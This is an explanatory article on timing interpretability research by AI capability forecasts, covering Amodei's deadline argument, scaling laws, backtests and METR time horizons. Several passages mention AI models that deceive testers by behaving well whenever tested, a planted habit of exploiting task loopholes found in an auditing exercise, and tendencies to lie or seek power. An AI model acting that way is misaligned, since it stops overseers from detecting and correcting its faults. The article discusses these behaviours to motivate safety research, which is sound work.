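# Using AI capability forecasts to time safety research such as interpretability

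## The case for setting interpretability research a deadline

AI capability forecasts predict what AI systems will be able to do at a given date, or after training with a given amount of computing power. Some AI developers and researchers use these forecasts to set deadlines for safety research, because they think a safety tool does little good if it arrives after the systems it is meant for. They mainly have in mind interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it.

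In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He gave Anthropic's goal as interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

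The goal falls three years before the earliest date in Amodei's bet. The wording may explain part of the difference, since detecting most problems is easier than reliably diagnosing very advanced systems. It also makes sense to read the goal as a target for effort, based on when the company thought it might need the tool. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted from seeking a full account of how models work to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

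### What interpretability looks for

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. It does this with a neural network, a very large set of numbers that the program combines with the input through many multiplications and additions. An automatic procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers during training, adjusting them gradually until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in all of this training. Models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, so it is a natural starting point for a forecast.

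Developers design the training process, and the model's mechanisms emerge from it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, reports that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind a model's abilities. Amodei compares training to growing a plant, where the grower chooses the water, sunlight and trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain precisely why it produced one word rather than another.

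Testing would make up for this ignorance with most software faults, but it may miss deception, because a model that deceives people might also behave well whenever it is tested. Amodei compares testing for deceit by talking to a model to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, which can be informative but is plainly unreliable. Looking inside the model would provide separate evidence.

Early work on image models found neurons, the individual units of a network, that responded to cars or to wheels, and traced how a car neuron drew on wheel neurons for the lower part of the picture. In language models, according to Amodei, a few neurons had a clear meaning, but the great majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. He attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Anthropic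 and other groups then used the sparse autoencoder, a technique from signal processing, to find combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to one recognisable concept.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei believed that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million would be at most about 3 percent of the total. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and watch what changes. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

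Features that act on one another in sequence form a circuit. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Dallas, which triggers one for Texas. "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". A circuit contains intermediate steps that may not appear in the answer. By April 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, all by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

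Amodei hoped to build a routine scan from these parts. It would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults in a finished model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and openings for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The developer would then retrain the model and scan it again, much as a doctor repeats an MRI to see whether a treatment is working. Amodei added that developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the scan's results, and should not consult the scan too often while adjusting the training, because it is useful only as long as it stays independent of the training process.

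Anthropic had run one early trial of the idea. A "red team" planted a fault in a model, such as a habit of exploiting a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. The trial is encouraging about diagnosis, but the blue teams knew there was a fault to find. A scan of a new model would have to find faults that nobody had planted and give some assurance when it found none. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for understanding a network: using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. They judged that the field still had "considerable distance to cover" before making satisfactory progress on most of its goals.

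### The argument in five premises

Amodei wrote an essay for the public and did not lay out a proof. Set out step by step, the deadline argument, which concludes that a safety tool must be ready by the date a forecast gives for some dangerous level of ability, needs five premises:

1. Forecasters can say by what date AI systems will reach a given level of capability.
2. Developers can name the capability threshold, meaning the level of ability at which the tool becomes necessary.
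3. Researchers can estimate the tool's lead time, meaning the time they need from now until it is reliable enough to use.
4. Extra effort now would shorten that lead time.
5. The threshold date will not itself move to suit the research.

The first three premises give the deadline and show whether the research is on course to meet it. Premise 4 makes the deadline a reason to act, since there would be no such reason if effort made no difference. Premise 5 makes the date a deadline, because the forecast would matter much less if developers could simply wait for the tool.

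The next three sections cover premise 1: predicting abilities from training compute, extending capability trends by date, and how past forecasts turned out. The choice of threshold in premise 2 and the lead time in premise 3 each have their own section. The section on allocating research effort when the date is uncertain covers premise 4. The section on company safety policies then compares dated goals with capability triggers, which rely on premise 2 but are meant to work without premise 1. The section on slowing capability development tests premise 5.

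### Putting numbers into the inequality

Let *L* be the lead time and *T* the time until AI systems reach the threshold, both counted from the same starting date. The tool arrives in time if

*L* < *T*.

Amodei's figures, counted in calendar years from 2025, give an *L* of 5 to 10 years and a *T* of 1 or 2. Interpretability would mature between 2030 and 2035, and the threshold could come in 2026 or 2027. The research would therefore mature three to nine years after the threshold.

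There are two ways to close such a gap. More effort could make the research go faster by some factor *s*, and developers could put off the threshold by some delay *d*. The condition then becomes

*L* / *s* < *T* + *d*.

Amodei proposed both shortening the lead time for interpretability and delaying the most powerful systems. He urged companies, universities and independent researchers to put more people on interpretability, and pointed out that many parts of the work don't need huge computing resources. To make room for a delay, he looked to export controls on advanced chips. If the controls kept the United States and its allies one or two years ahead of China, they could use part of that lead to make interpretability more solid before going on to the most powerful systems. The table shows what his figures imply if they use the whole lead, which is more than he suggested.

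| | Most favourable figures | Least favourable figures |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time *L* | 5 years | 10 years |
| Time to threshold *T* | 2 years | 1 year |
| Shortfall *L* − *T* | 3 years | 9 years |
| Speed-up needed with no delay | more than 2.5 times | more than 10 times |
| Delay *d* | 2 years | 1 year |
| Speed-up needed with that delay | more than 1.25 times | more than 5 times |

A delay greatly reduces the speed-up that research needs. Under the favourable figures, research has to go two and a half times as fast from the first day if there is no delay, but only a little over a quarter faster with a two-year delay, which a well-funded field might manage. Under the least favourable figures, the required speed-up is so large that neither measure looks sufficient at the size Amodei discussed. To argue that even one year matters, Amodei noted that a year earlier nobody could trace a network's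 reasoning or identify millions of concepts inside it.

These figures are less certain than the arithmetic suggests. "As soon as 2026 or 2027" is the earliest timing Amodei thought possible, whereas "within 5–10 years" is a range he would bet on. Comparing the early end of one estimate with the likely range of another overstates the expected gap. Since *L* and *T* are both uncertain, what matters is the probability that *L* is smaller than *T*, which the essay doesn't estimate. Amodei seems to have seen a serious chance of missing the deadline.

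### Where the argument is open to dispute

The result is most sensitive to the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. With that date in the inequality, even a ten-year lead time leaves twelve years to spare. But when a survey asked the same question one year earlier, the median was 2060. Forecasts by other methods have also moved earlier, so 2047 is a poor guide to current opinion, and a median that shifts by 13 years in one year is hard to use as a deadline. The review adds that nobody can check a forecaster's record on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people), because no such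 forecast has yet come due. It recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios and advises against optimising a plan around a single date.

Amodei's confidence rests on scaling laws, fitted equations that relate a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that with more compute and more training tasks, AI systems get predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill that developers can measure. He thought powerful AI might be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further, and granted that the trend was not certain to continue. Forecasters still have to translate a smooth trend in measured skill into a date for a particular level of ability.

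Amodei had described that level in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can pursue separate tasks or work together. Amodei first used this definition to discuss the benefits of AI, and interpretability may not become necessary at exactly this point. A model might be able to deceive its testers well before it outdoes Nobel laureates in biology, in which case the relevant *T* is shorter than the one in the table.

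It is also unclear whether the tool is ever strictly necessary. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues against treating it as the only way to detect deception, and sees it as one valuable safeguard among several, including honeypots, which tempt a model into revealing its intentions. Amodei himself wrote that the race is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance improves the ability to find problems. If that is right, the inequality is too strict. A partly working tool in 2027 would have some value, and a complete one in 2030 would still be useful for the systems of 2030. The deadline then marks a time after which each further year of delay carries more risk.

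The lead time is less well supported than the forecast. Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years was a bet based on the field's current trajectory and encouraging recent results on circuits and on testing models, and he showed no calculation. How much extra researchers could shorten it depends on how much of the work must be done in sequence. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei observed that scientific experiments often build on one another, so a major project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce. He was writing about fields such as medicine, where experiments can go only as fast as cells grow and patients respond. Data on artificial networks is much easier to collect than data on brains, but interpretability researchers may still need one discovery before they can see what the next experiment should be. For instance, sparse autoencoders came before the tracing of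 circuits.

Amodei's recommendations are easier to defend than his dates. He called faster research, disclosure rules for AI companies and export controls good ideas in their own right, with few meaningful downsides, and a reader who expects powerful AI in 2040 could readily accept the first two. The forecast matters more when a measure requires giving something up, as when a company moves staff from other safety work to meet a 2027 goal or holds back a model it could sell.

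The essay's claims about premise 5 are in tension. Amodei calls the technology's progress inexorable, and says in a footnote that he is "quite skeptical" that any slowdown to address risk is possible, even among companies in democratic countries, given the money at stake. Yet his plan to use a lead over China to allow for delay assumes that those same companies would slow down once they were safely ahead. Export controls could make a delay less dangerous for the countries that chose it, but they would not stop American companies from racing each other. Amodei allows that truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible", and thinks interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. By September 2026, he was calling outright for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

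Forecasts can also bring the threshold date forward. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, and so may speed up the development they predict. Their example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a schedule that chip makers felt they had to keep. A widely believed forecast of powerful AI by 2027 could attract money and staff that make 2027 more likely, leaving interpretability researchers with less time than they would have had without the forecast.

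## Predicting abilities from training compute

Premise 1 of the deadline argument assumes that forecasters can predict when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. Training compute is a convenient starting point because developers decide how much to buy before a training run begins. Forecasters can use scaling laws to predict the model's error from its training compute, often accurately. Predicting what abilities a model with that error will have, and when such a model will arrive, is much less reliable.

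### The equation for loss

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −log *p* over a large body of text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted their final losses with the equation

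*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*.

*L* is now the loss, not the lead time of the previous section. *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training. *A* and *B* set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

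The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold therefore divides the size penalty by about 2.2, and increasing the amount of text tenfold divides the data penalty by about 1.9. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations because, for each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

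The table applies the equation to two DeepMind models trained with similar amounts of compute. Gopher is the older and larger model, and Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their law.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters *N* | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens *D* | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute 6*ND* | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Floor *E* | 1.69 | 1.69 |
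| Size penalty *A*/*N*^*a* | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty *B*/*D*^*b* | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss *L* | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher has the smaller size penalty, but it was trained on so little text that its total loss comes out higher. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher.

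In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected this, finding that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They traced much of the difference to the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning rate schedule in all their runs, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. Most of their runs also used small models. In the two years after the 2020 advice, several of the largest models, including Gopher, were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

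In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found errors in the corrected law too. They recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the equation again, obtaining *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2085, *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the published value of *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data penalty by about 13 percent. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new ones implied about 20, the ratio that Chinchilla actually used. The new fit still supported the equal-growth rule, but the mistakes had made the original estimates look too precise, since error bars as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

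Near the original data, the two sets of constants predict similar losses. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 1.94 and the corrected ones 1.97. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its text, which would use a hundred times the compute, they give 1.81 and 1.89. The 1.81 figure is slightly below the lowest loss the corrected equation allows for a model of any size.

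Better fitting removes only some of the uncertainty in extrapolating to larger amounts of compute. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. It then extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. On artificial data, though, estimates from two fits both within 1 percent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

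Careful teams have nonetheless predicted loss well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company accurately predicted its final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A more recent test used Delphi, an open series of models trained with a single recipe. According to *Meta Models* (2026), the Delphi team's forecast missed the losses of seven larger runs by 0.018 on average, although the largest used 333 times the compute of any run in the fit. A plain Chinchilla-style equation missed by 0.149. The equation alone is therefore unreliable far beyond the compute range it was fitted to, and much of the accuracy comes from controlling the training recipe so that small runs resemble large ones.

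### From loss to success at a task

Developers need a safety tool when a model gains a specific ability, such as planning a cyberattack or noticing that it is being tested. Knowing that the model's loss has reached 1.8 doesn't tell them whether it has that ability. Loss averages over everything in the text, including spelling, grammar and football scores, so a small change in loss can hide a large change in one skill.

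OpenAI also tried to predict programming skill, using HumanEval, a set of problems that a computer can mark automatically. It assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute. Before GPT-4's training finished, the company registered forecasts based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

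The restriction to easier problems matters more than the success, because the method needs every small model to solve each problem at least occasionally. Otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. Abilities that worry a safety team are likely to be entirely absent in small models. OpenAI also reported that its earlier models got worse at a task called Hindsight Neglect as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecaster who had extended it would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

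Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict, although they look easier. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the probability that models place on wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent will answer correctly if the three wrong answers get 25, 25 and 20 percent, but incorrectly if one of them gets 40 percent. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one, and the loss on ordinary text contains little information about the wrong answers.

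### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. Scores on tests of these abilities stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a developer's next model could have one that the developer couldn't have predicted from the trend in earlier models' scores.

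Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce the whole answer about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent accuracy per token it succeeds 11 percent of the time, at 90 percent it succeeds 35 percent, and at 99 percent it succeeds 90 percent. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the score stays flat and then rises sharply. Plotting accuracy per token would remove the jump.

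This helps a forecaster who can find the underlying quantity that changes smoothly. It is less reassuring to a safety team, because an attack that needs ten correct steps works only when all ten are correct. The all-or-nothing score may be the right one for deciding when a safeguard is necessary, even if another score is better for predicting the danger.

Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on two multiple-choice exams using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in all the probabilities. All three stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. Forecasters could still predict such a jump, since loss is predictable, but they would have to know the critical level for each ability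 before any model had reached it.

Chance also affects whether and when a model acquires an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied small models from the open Pythia family, with ten training runs at each size that differed only in their random starting values. On a task that required copying a repeated pattern, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. Each successful model acquired the ability abruptly and at an unpredictable point in its training, though larger models acquired it earlier on average.

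The team then looked inside the models for the cause. Several attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to draw on, had changed their patterns just as the ability appeared. When the researchers copied the new patterns from 16 heads into a version of the model saved just before that moment, that version gained most of the ability. This shows that one ability can change suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. But the tasks were simple and the models tiny by present standards, so the results do not show that a frontier model would learn to deceive in the same way.

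The two sides of the dispute are partly describing different things. The average score on a benchmark with hundreds of problems usually rises smoothly, because models start solving different problems at different times, but a single ability can still appear abruptly. Forecasts therefore work best for broad averages, whereas a capability threshold often concerns one specific ability. The 2025 paper *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* points towards forecasting the probability that a model of a given size will have an ability. However, repeated training runs at the frontier cost too much for anyone to measure that probability directly.

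### A backtest from start to finish

A backtest fits a forecasting method to earlier data only, then compares its predictions with later data. For a forecast based on compute, the models trained with less compute serve as the earlier data, and the model trained with the most compute serves as the later data. The forecaster must not use the highest-compute model's result when choosing the constants, or the test will overstate the method's accuracy.

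Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, using tasks where the model must write out an answer. They used eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at several points in training. Training compute across these saved versions varied by a factor of about 100,000. The tasks were 128 school math problems from GSM8K and 128 harder competition problems from MATH.

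The researchers measured the pass rate at *k* attempts, the probability that at least one of *k* answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. They fitted the equation

−log(pass rate at *k*) = *E*ₖ + *C*ₖ/*C*^*a*ₖ,

where *C* is training compute and the three constants *E*ₖ, *C*ₖ and *a*ₖ depend on the number of attempts. The target was the 12-billion-parameter model at the end of its training, which had used about 2.2 × 10²² operations. They fitted the equation to all models below some limit on compute, extended it to the target and recorded the error. Then they raised the limit and repeated the process, to see how close the fitted models had to come before the forecast was any good.

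On GSM8K, the forecasts with 1 or 100 attempts became reliable once the largest fitted model had used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the threshold was about a thirtieth. Below these thresholds, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

Within the limits, the relative error levelled off at about 0.1 for 1 and 100 attempts and somewhere below 1 for 10,000. These figures refer to the logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate is 5 percent, a relative error of 0.1 puts the forecast between roughly 3.7 and 6.8 percent. The error for 10,000 attempts is less serious than it sounds. With that many attempts, the models solved nearly all the problems, so the logarithm was close to zero and even small misses were large in proportion. At a true pass rate of 95 percent, a relative error of 0.9 would put the forecast between about 91 and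 99.5 percent.

More attempts also changed the fitted law. With one attempt, the floor *E*ₖ was about 2, which would cap the pass rate at roughly 14 percent regardless of training compute. The floor vanished by about 100 attempts, and the exponent rose from 0.12 to 0.38 as attempts increased, so each increase in training compute produced a larger gain. The cap applies only to models built like Pythia. GPT-4, whose training included part of the GSM8K practice material, scored 92 percent on the same test in 2023. A law fitted to one family of models can forecast the next member of that family and still be badly wrong about models trained differently.

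Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a law that predicts the pass rate from the probability a model assigns to a correct worked solution. The law's constants stayed stable even when it was fitted to models that used five orders of magnitude less compute than the target model. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the others, but using it in advance would require first predicting the probability the new model will assign to the solution.

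### Getting a signal from models that score zero

The two-orders-of-magnitude limit exists partly because small models fail almost every problem. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get around this by giving the models help. They show the model the start of a worked solution, show it the solution with some words hidden, or blend its choice of each word with a stronger model's. With enough help, even small models score above zero. The researchers fit one S-shaped curve relating score to both compute and the amount of help, then use it to predict how a larger model would score without help.

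A backtest on the Delphi models used a curve fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³, a thousand times as much. The true score was 25.9 percent, and the forecast came within 3 percentage points. A standard scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the target's compute. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

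This is the most promising advance for predicting abilities that have not yet appeared, and safety teams could use it to look for warning signs in small models. But someone must already know the solution, and the blending version also requires a stronger model. Both are easy to supply for school mathematics but would be hard to supply for a form of deception that no model has yet carried out. The main results also exclude cases in which every model in the family scored zero on the original test, so they don't show whether hints could give warning of an ability that even the largest available model lacks.

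### What a given amount of compute makes possible

Models with the same training compute can differ widely in ability, because developers do a lot to them after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how well the best models perform at each level of compute. It fits a boundary, meant to lie above 98 percent of models, to the scores of thousands of open models on six benchmarks. The boundary is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts low, rises with the logarithm of compute and levels off at a ceiling.

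The researchers split the models into four periods by date, fitted a sigmoid curve to one period and tested it on the next. If the forecast was well calibrated, 98 percent of the newer models would fall below the curve. The sigmoid missed that share by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. Knowing the compute helped, but by less than the smooth curves might suggest. The test covered only levels of compute that occurred in both periods, so it shows how well the relationship lasts from one period to the next, but not whether it extends to larger models.

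The boundary was stable on four of the six benchmarks, with errors within 2 points. It kept rising on hard mathematics problems and moved somewhat on a test of following instructions. In a separate analysis by model size, the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3 to 94 percent in mathematics between the start and end of the data, and from 15 to 52 percent on a broad test of knowledge. A forecaster at the start who knew exactly how large later models would be could still have missed nearly all of the progress in mathematics.

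Zhang and colleagues also fitted the curve to commercial frontier models whose compute is known, using GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The simple sigmoid closely matched a more flexible curve. This supports using a sigmoid for frontier models, but comparing two curves on the same data is a weaker test than predicting the scores of later models.

### Forecasting a run that has already begun

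A developer can also wait until training starts and use the early part of the run to forecast the rest. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasting methods on 682 real training runs. Each forecaster received the first 20 percent of a run and predicted the rest. Some fitted a curve to the numbers, and others had learned from records of past runs. The rest were general language models, which also received the run's settings, a description and parts of the code.

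The skill score in the table compares each method's error with the error from repeating the last known value. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than repetition scores 0. Reinforcement learning, in the second column, trains a model by having it attempt tasks and using a reward to strengthen whatever worked. The last column covers runs that members of the public uploaded, often with sparse records.

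| Forecaster | Loss curves | Reinforcement-learning rewards | Public runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best curve fitter | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Small model trained on 8,727 past runs | 0.71 to 0.73 | −0.32 | not given |

On smooth loss curves, the language models were only slightly better than a curve fitter given no information about the experiment. Their advantage was much larger on rewards, which rise and fall erratically. About a third of Claude Opus 5's lead on rewards came from the description and code. The small trained model did best on loss but worse than repetition on rewards, and giving it more past runs made its reward forecasts worse. Existing predictors of the same kind also lagged. One, retrained on the team's collection of runs, scored 0.43 on pretraining and slightly below zero on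 fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular uses.

When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol three related runs to consult, its error in predicting loss curves fell by 39 percent, but letting the language models run programs and search the literature helped little. None of the methods reliably warned that a run would fail. The best general-purpose monitor caught 41 percent of the runs that later failed, with false alarms on one in five healthy runs.

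These forecasts extend only to the end of a single training run, which is too short a horizon for scheduling research that takes years. A developer could still use them partway through training to see that a model was on course for a higher capability level than planned. The weak results on predicting rewards limit even that use, because many of the newest abilities develop during reinforcement learning.

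### From compute to a date

A scaling law describes what a model will do if somebody trains it with a certain amount of compute. To get a date, a forecaster must also predict when somebody will. As Sarma and colleagues describe them, forecasts of this kind add trends in processing power, investment in hardware and the compute that developers devote to training. If an ability needs *R* times the compute of today's largest run, and the compute of the largest runs grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

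log *R* / log *g*.

An ability that needs a hundred times today's compute is 3.3 years away if compute grows fourfold a year, and 6.6 years away if it grows twofold. If better methods also cut the compute needed for the same ability to a third each year, *g* rises from 4 to 12 and the wait falls to less than two years. These rates are illustrative, but they show that the forecast of spending and efficiency can matter as much as the scaling law. Errors in the law also affect the date. At fourfold growth, the 14-fold to 146-fold disagreements that Mlodozeniec and Frei found would put the forecast dates about two to three and a half years apart, compared with Amodei's total of one or two years to reach the threshold.

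The laws were also built for pretraining, while recent gains have come from reinforcement learning and from compute used at answer time, when a model writes out long reasoning or makes many attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that models fresh from pretraining scored far below the boundary in mathematics, so most of the best models' mathematical ability depended on later training. In the Pythia backtest, extra attempts changed both the ceiling and the slope of the law without any change to the model. A forecast that counts only pretraining compute leaves out these gains, so it will tend to predict that models reach a capability threshold later than they do. A deadline for interpretability research based on that forecast would then be too late.

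## Extending capability trends by date

Trend extrapolation includes gains that forecasts based on training compute leave out, because it does not depend on what caused the progress. A forecaster measures what the best models could do when they were released, calculates how fast that has been improving, and assumes the rate will continue. This gives a date without a separate forecast of spending or efficiency.

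Extending a trend by date requires a scale that can rank models released years apart. Most benchmarks can't do this, because early models score almost nothing on them and within a few years the best models get nearly everything right. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for risky abilities, built a scale from the time people take to do tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built one by combining many benchmarks.

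### Measuring ability in human working time

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. METR explains the method on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as new models come out. The tasks are mostly in software and range from looking up a fact to jobs that take a person more than a day. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

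Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR measures the time humans take on its tasks. METR recruits software engineers and times them, usually over about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so one success in an hour and another in four hours would give two hours. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR couldn't get usable times this way and relied on an expert's figure.

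AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. How long the AI takes doesn't count. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. The constant *β* sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50 percent, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*).

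Suppose *β* is 0.69, which halves the odds of success each time the task length doubles, and the model's 50 percent horizon is eight hours. The model would then complete 80 percent of two-hour tasks, 67 percent of four-hour tasks, and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would therefore be two hours. A company that wants dependable work should care most about the two-hour figure, while a safety team guarding against an attack that has to succeed only once in several attempts might care more about the 32-hour figure.

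The 80 percent figure is less trustworthy than the 50 percent one. The curve has only two adjustable constants per model, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledged in a note on the method's limits that a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80 percent horizon. The improvement flattens the whole curve, even if the model is as reliable as before on short tasks.

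METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line through the models that set records. The slope gives the doubling time, the number of months in which the best horizon doubles. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons. The straight line therefore reflects exponential growth in the data rather than an assumption built into the method.

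METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same pattern outside software, including in self-driving and computer use. Individual results were noisy but together pointed to a similar trend. The method works less well where longer tasks aren't reliably harder for AI. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a weak link in video understanding between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it.

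### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon is *H*₀ at the start and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025. A seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours, twenty months later in November 2026. The table also gives the results for two shorter doubling times. For each doubling time *d*, it shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 27 hours to a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours), using *d* × log₂(target/27).

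| Doubling time | Predicted horizon, November 2026 | Wait from 27 hours to a working month | Wait from 27 hours to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | 18 months | 43 months |
| 4 months | 32 hours | 11 months | 25 months |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours | 9 months | 22 months |

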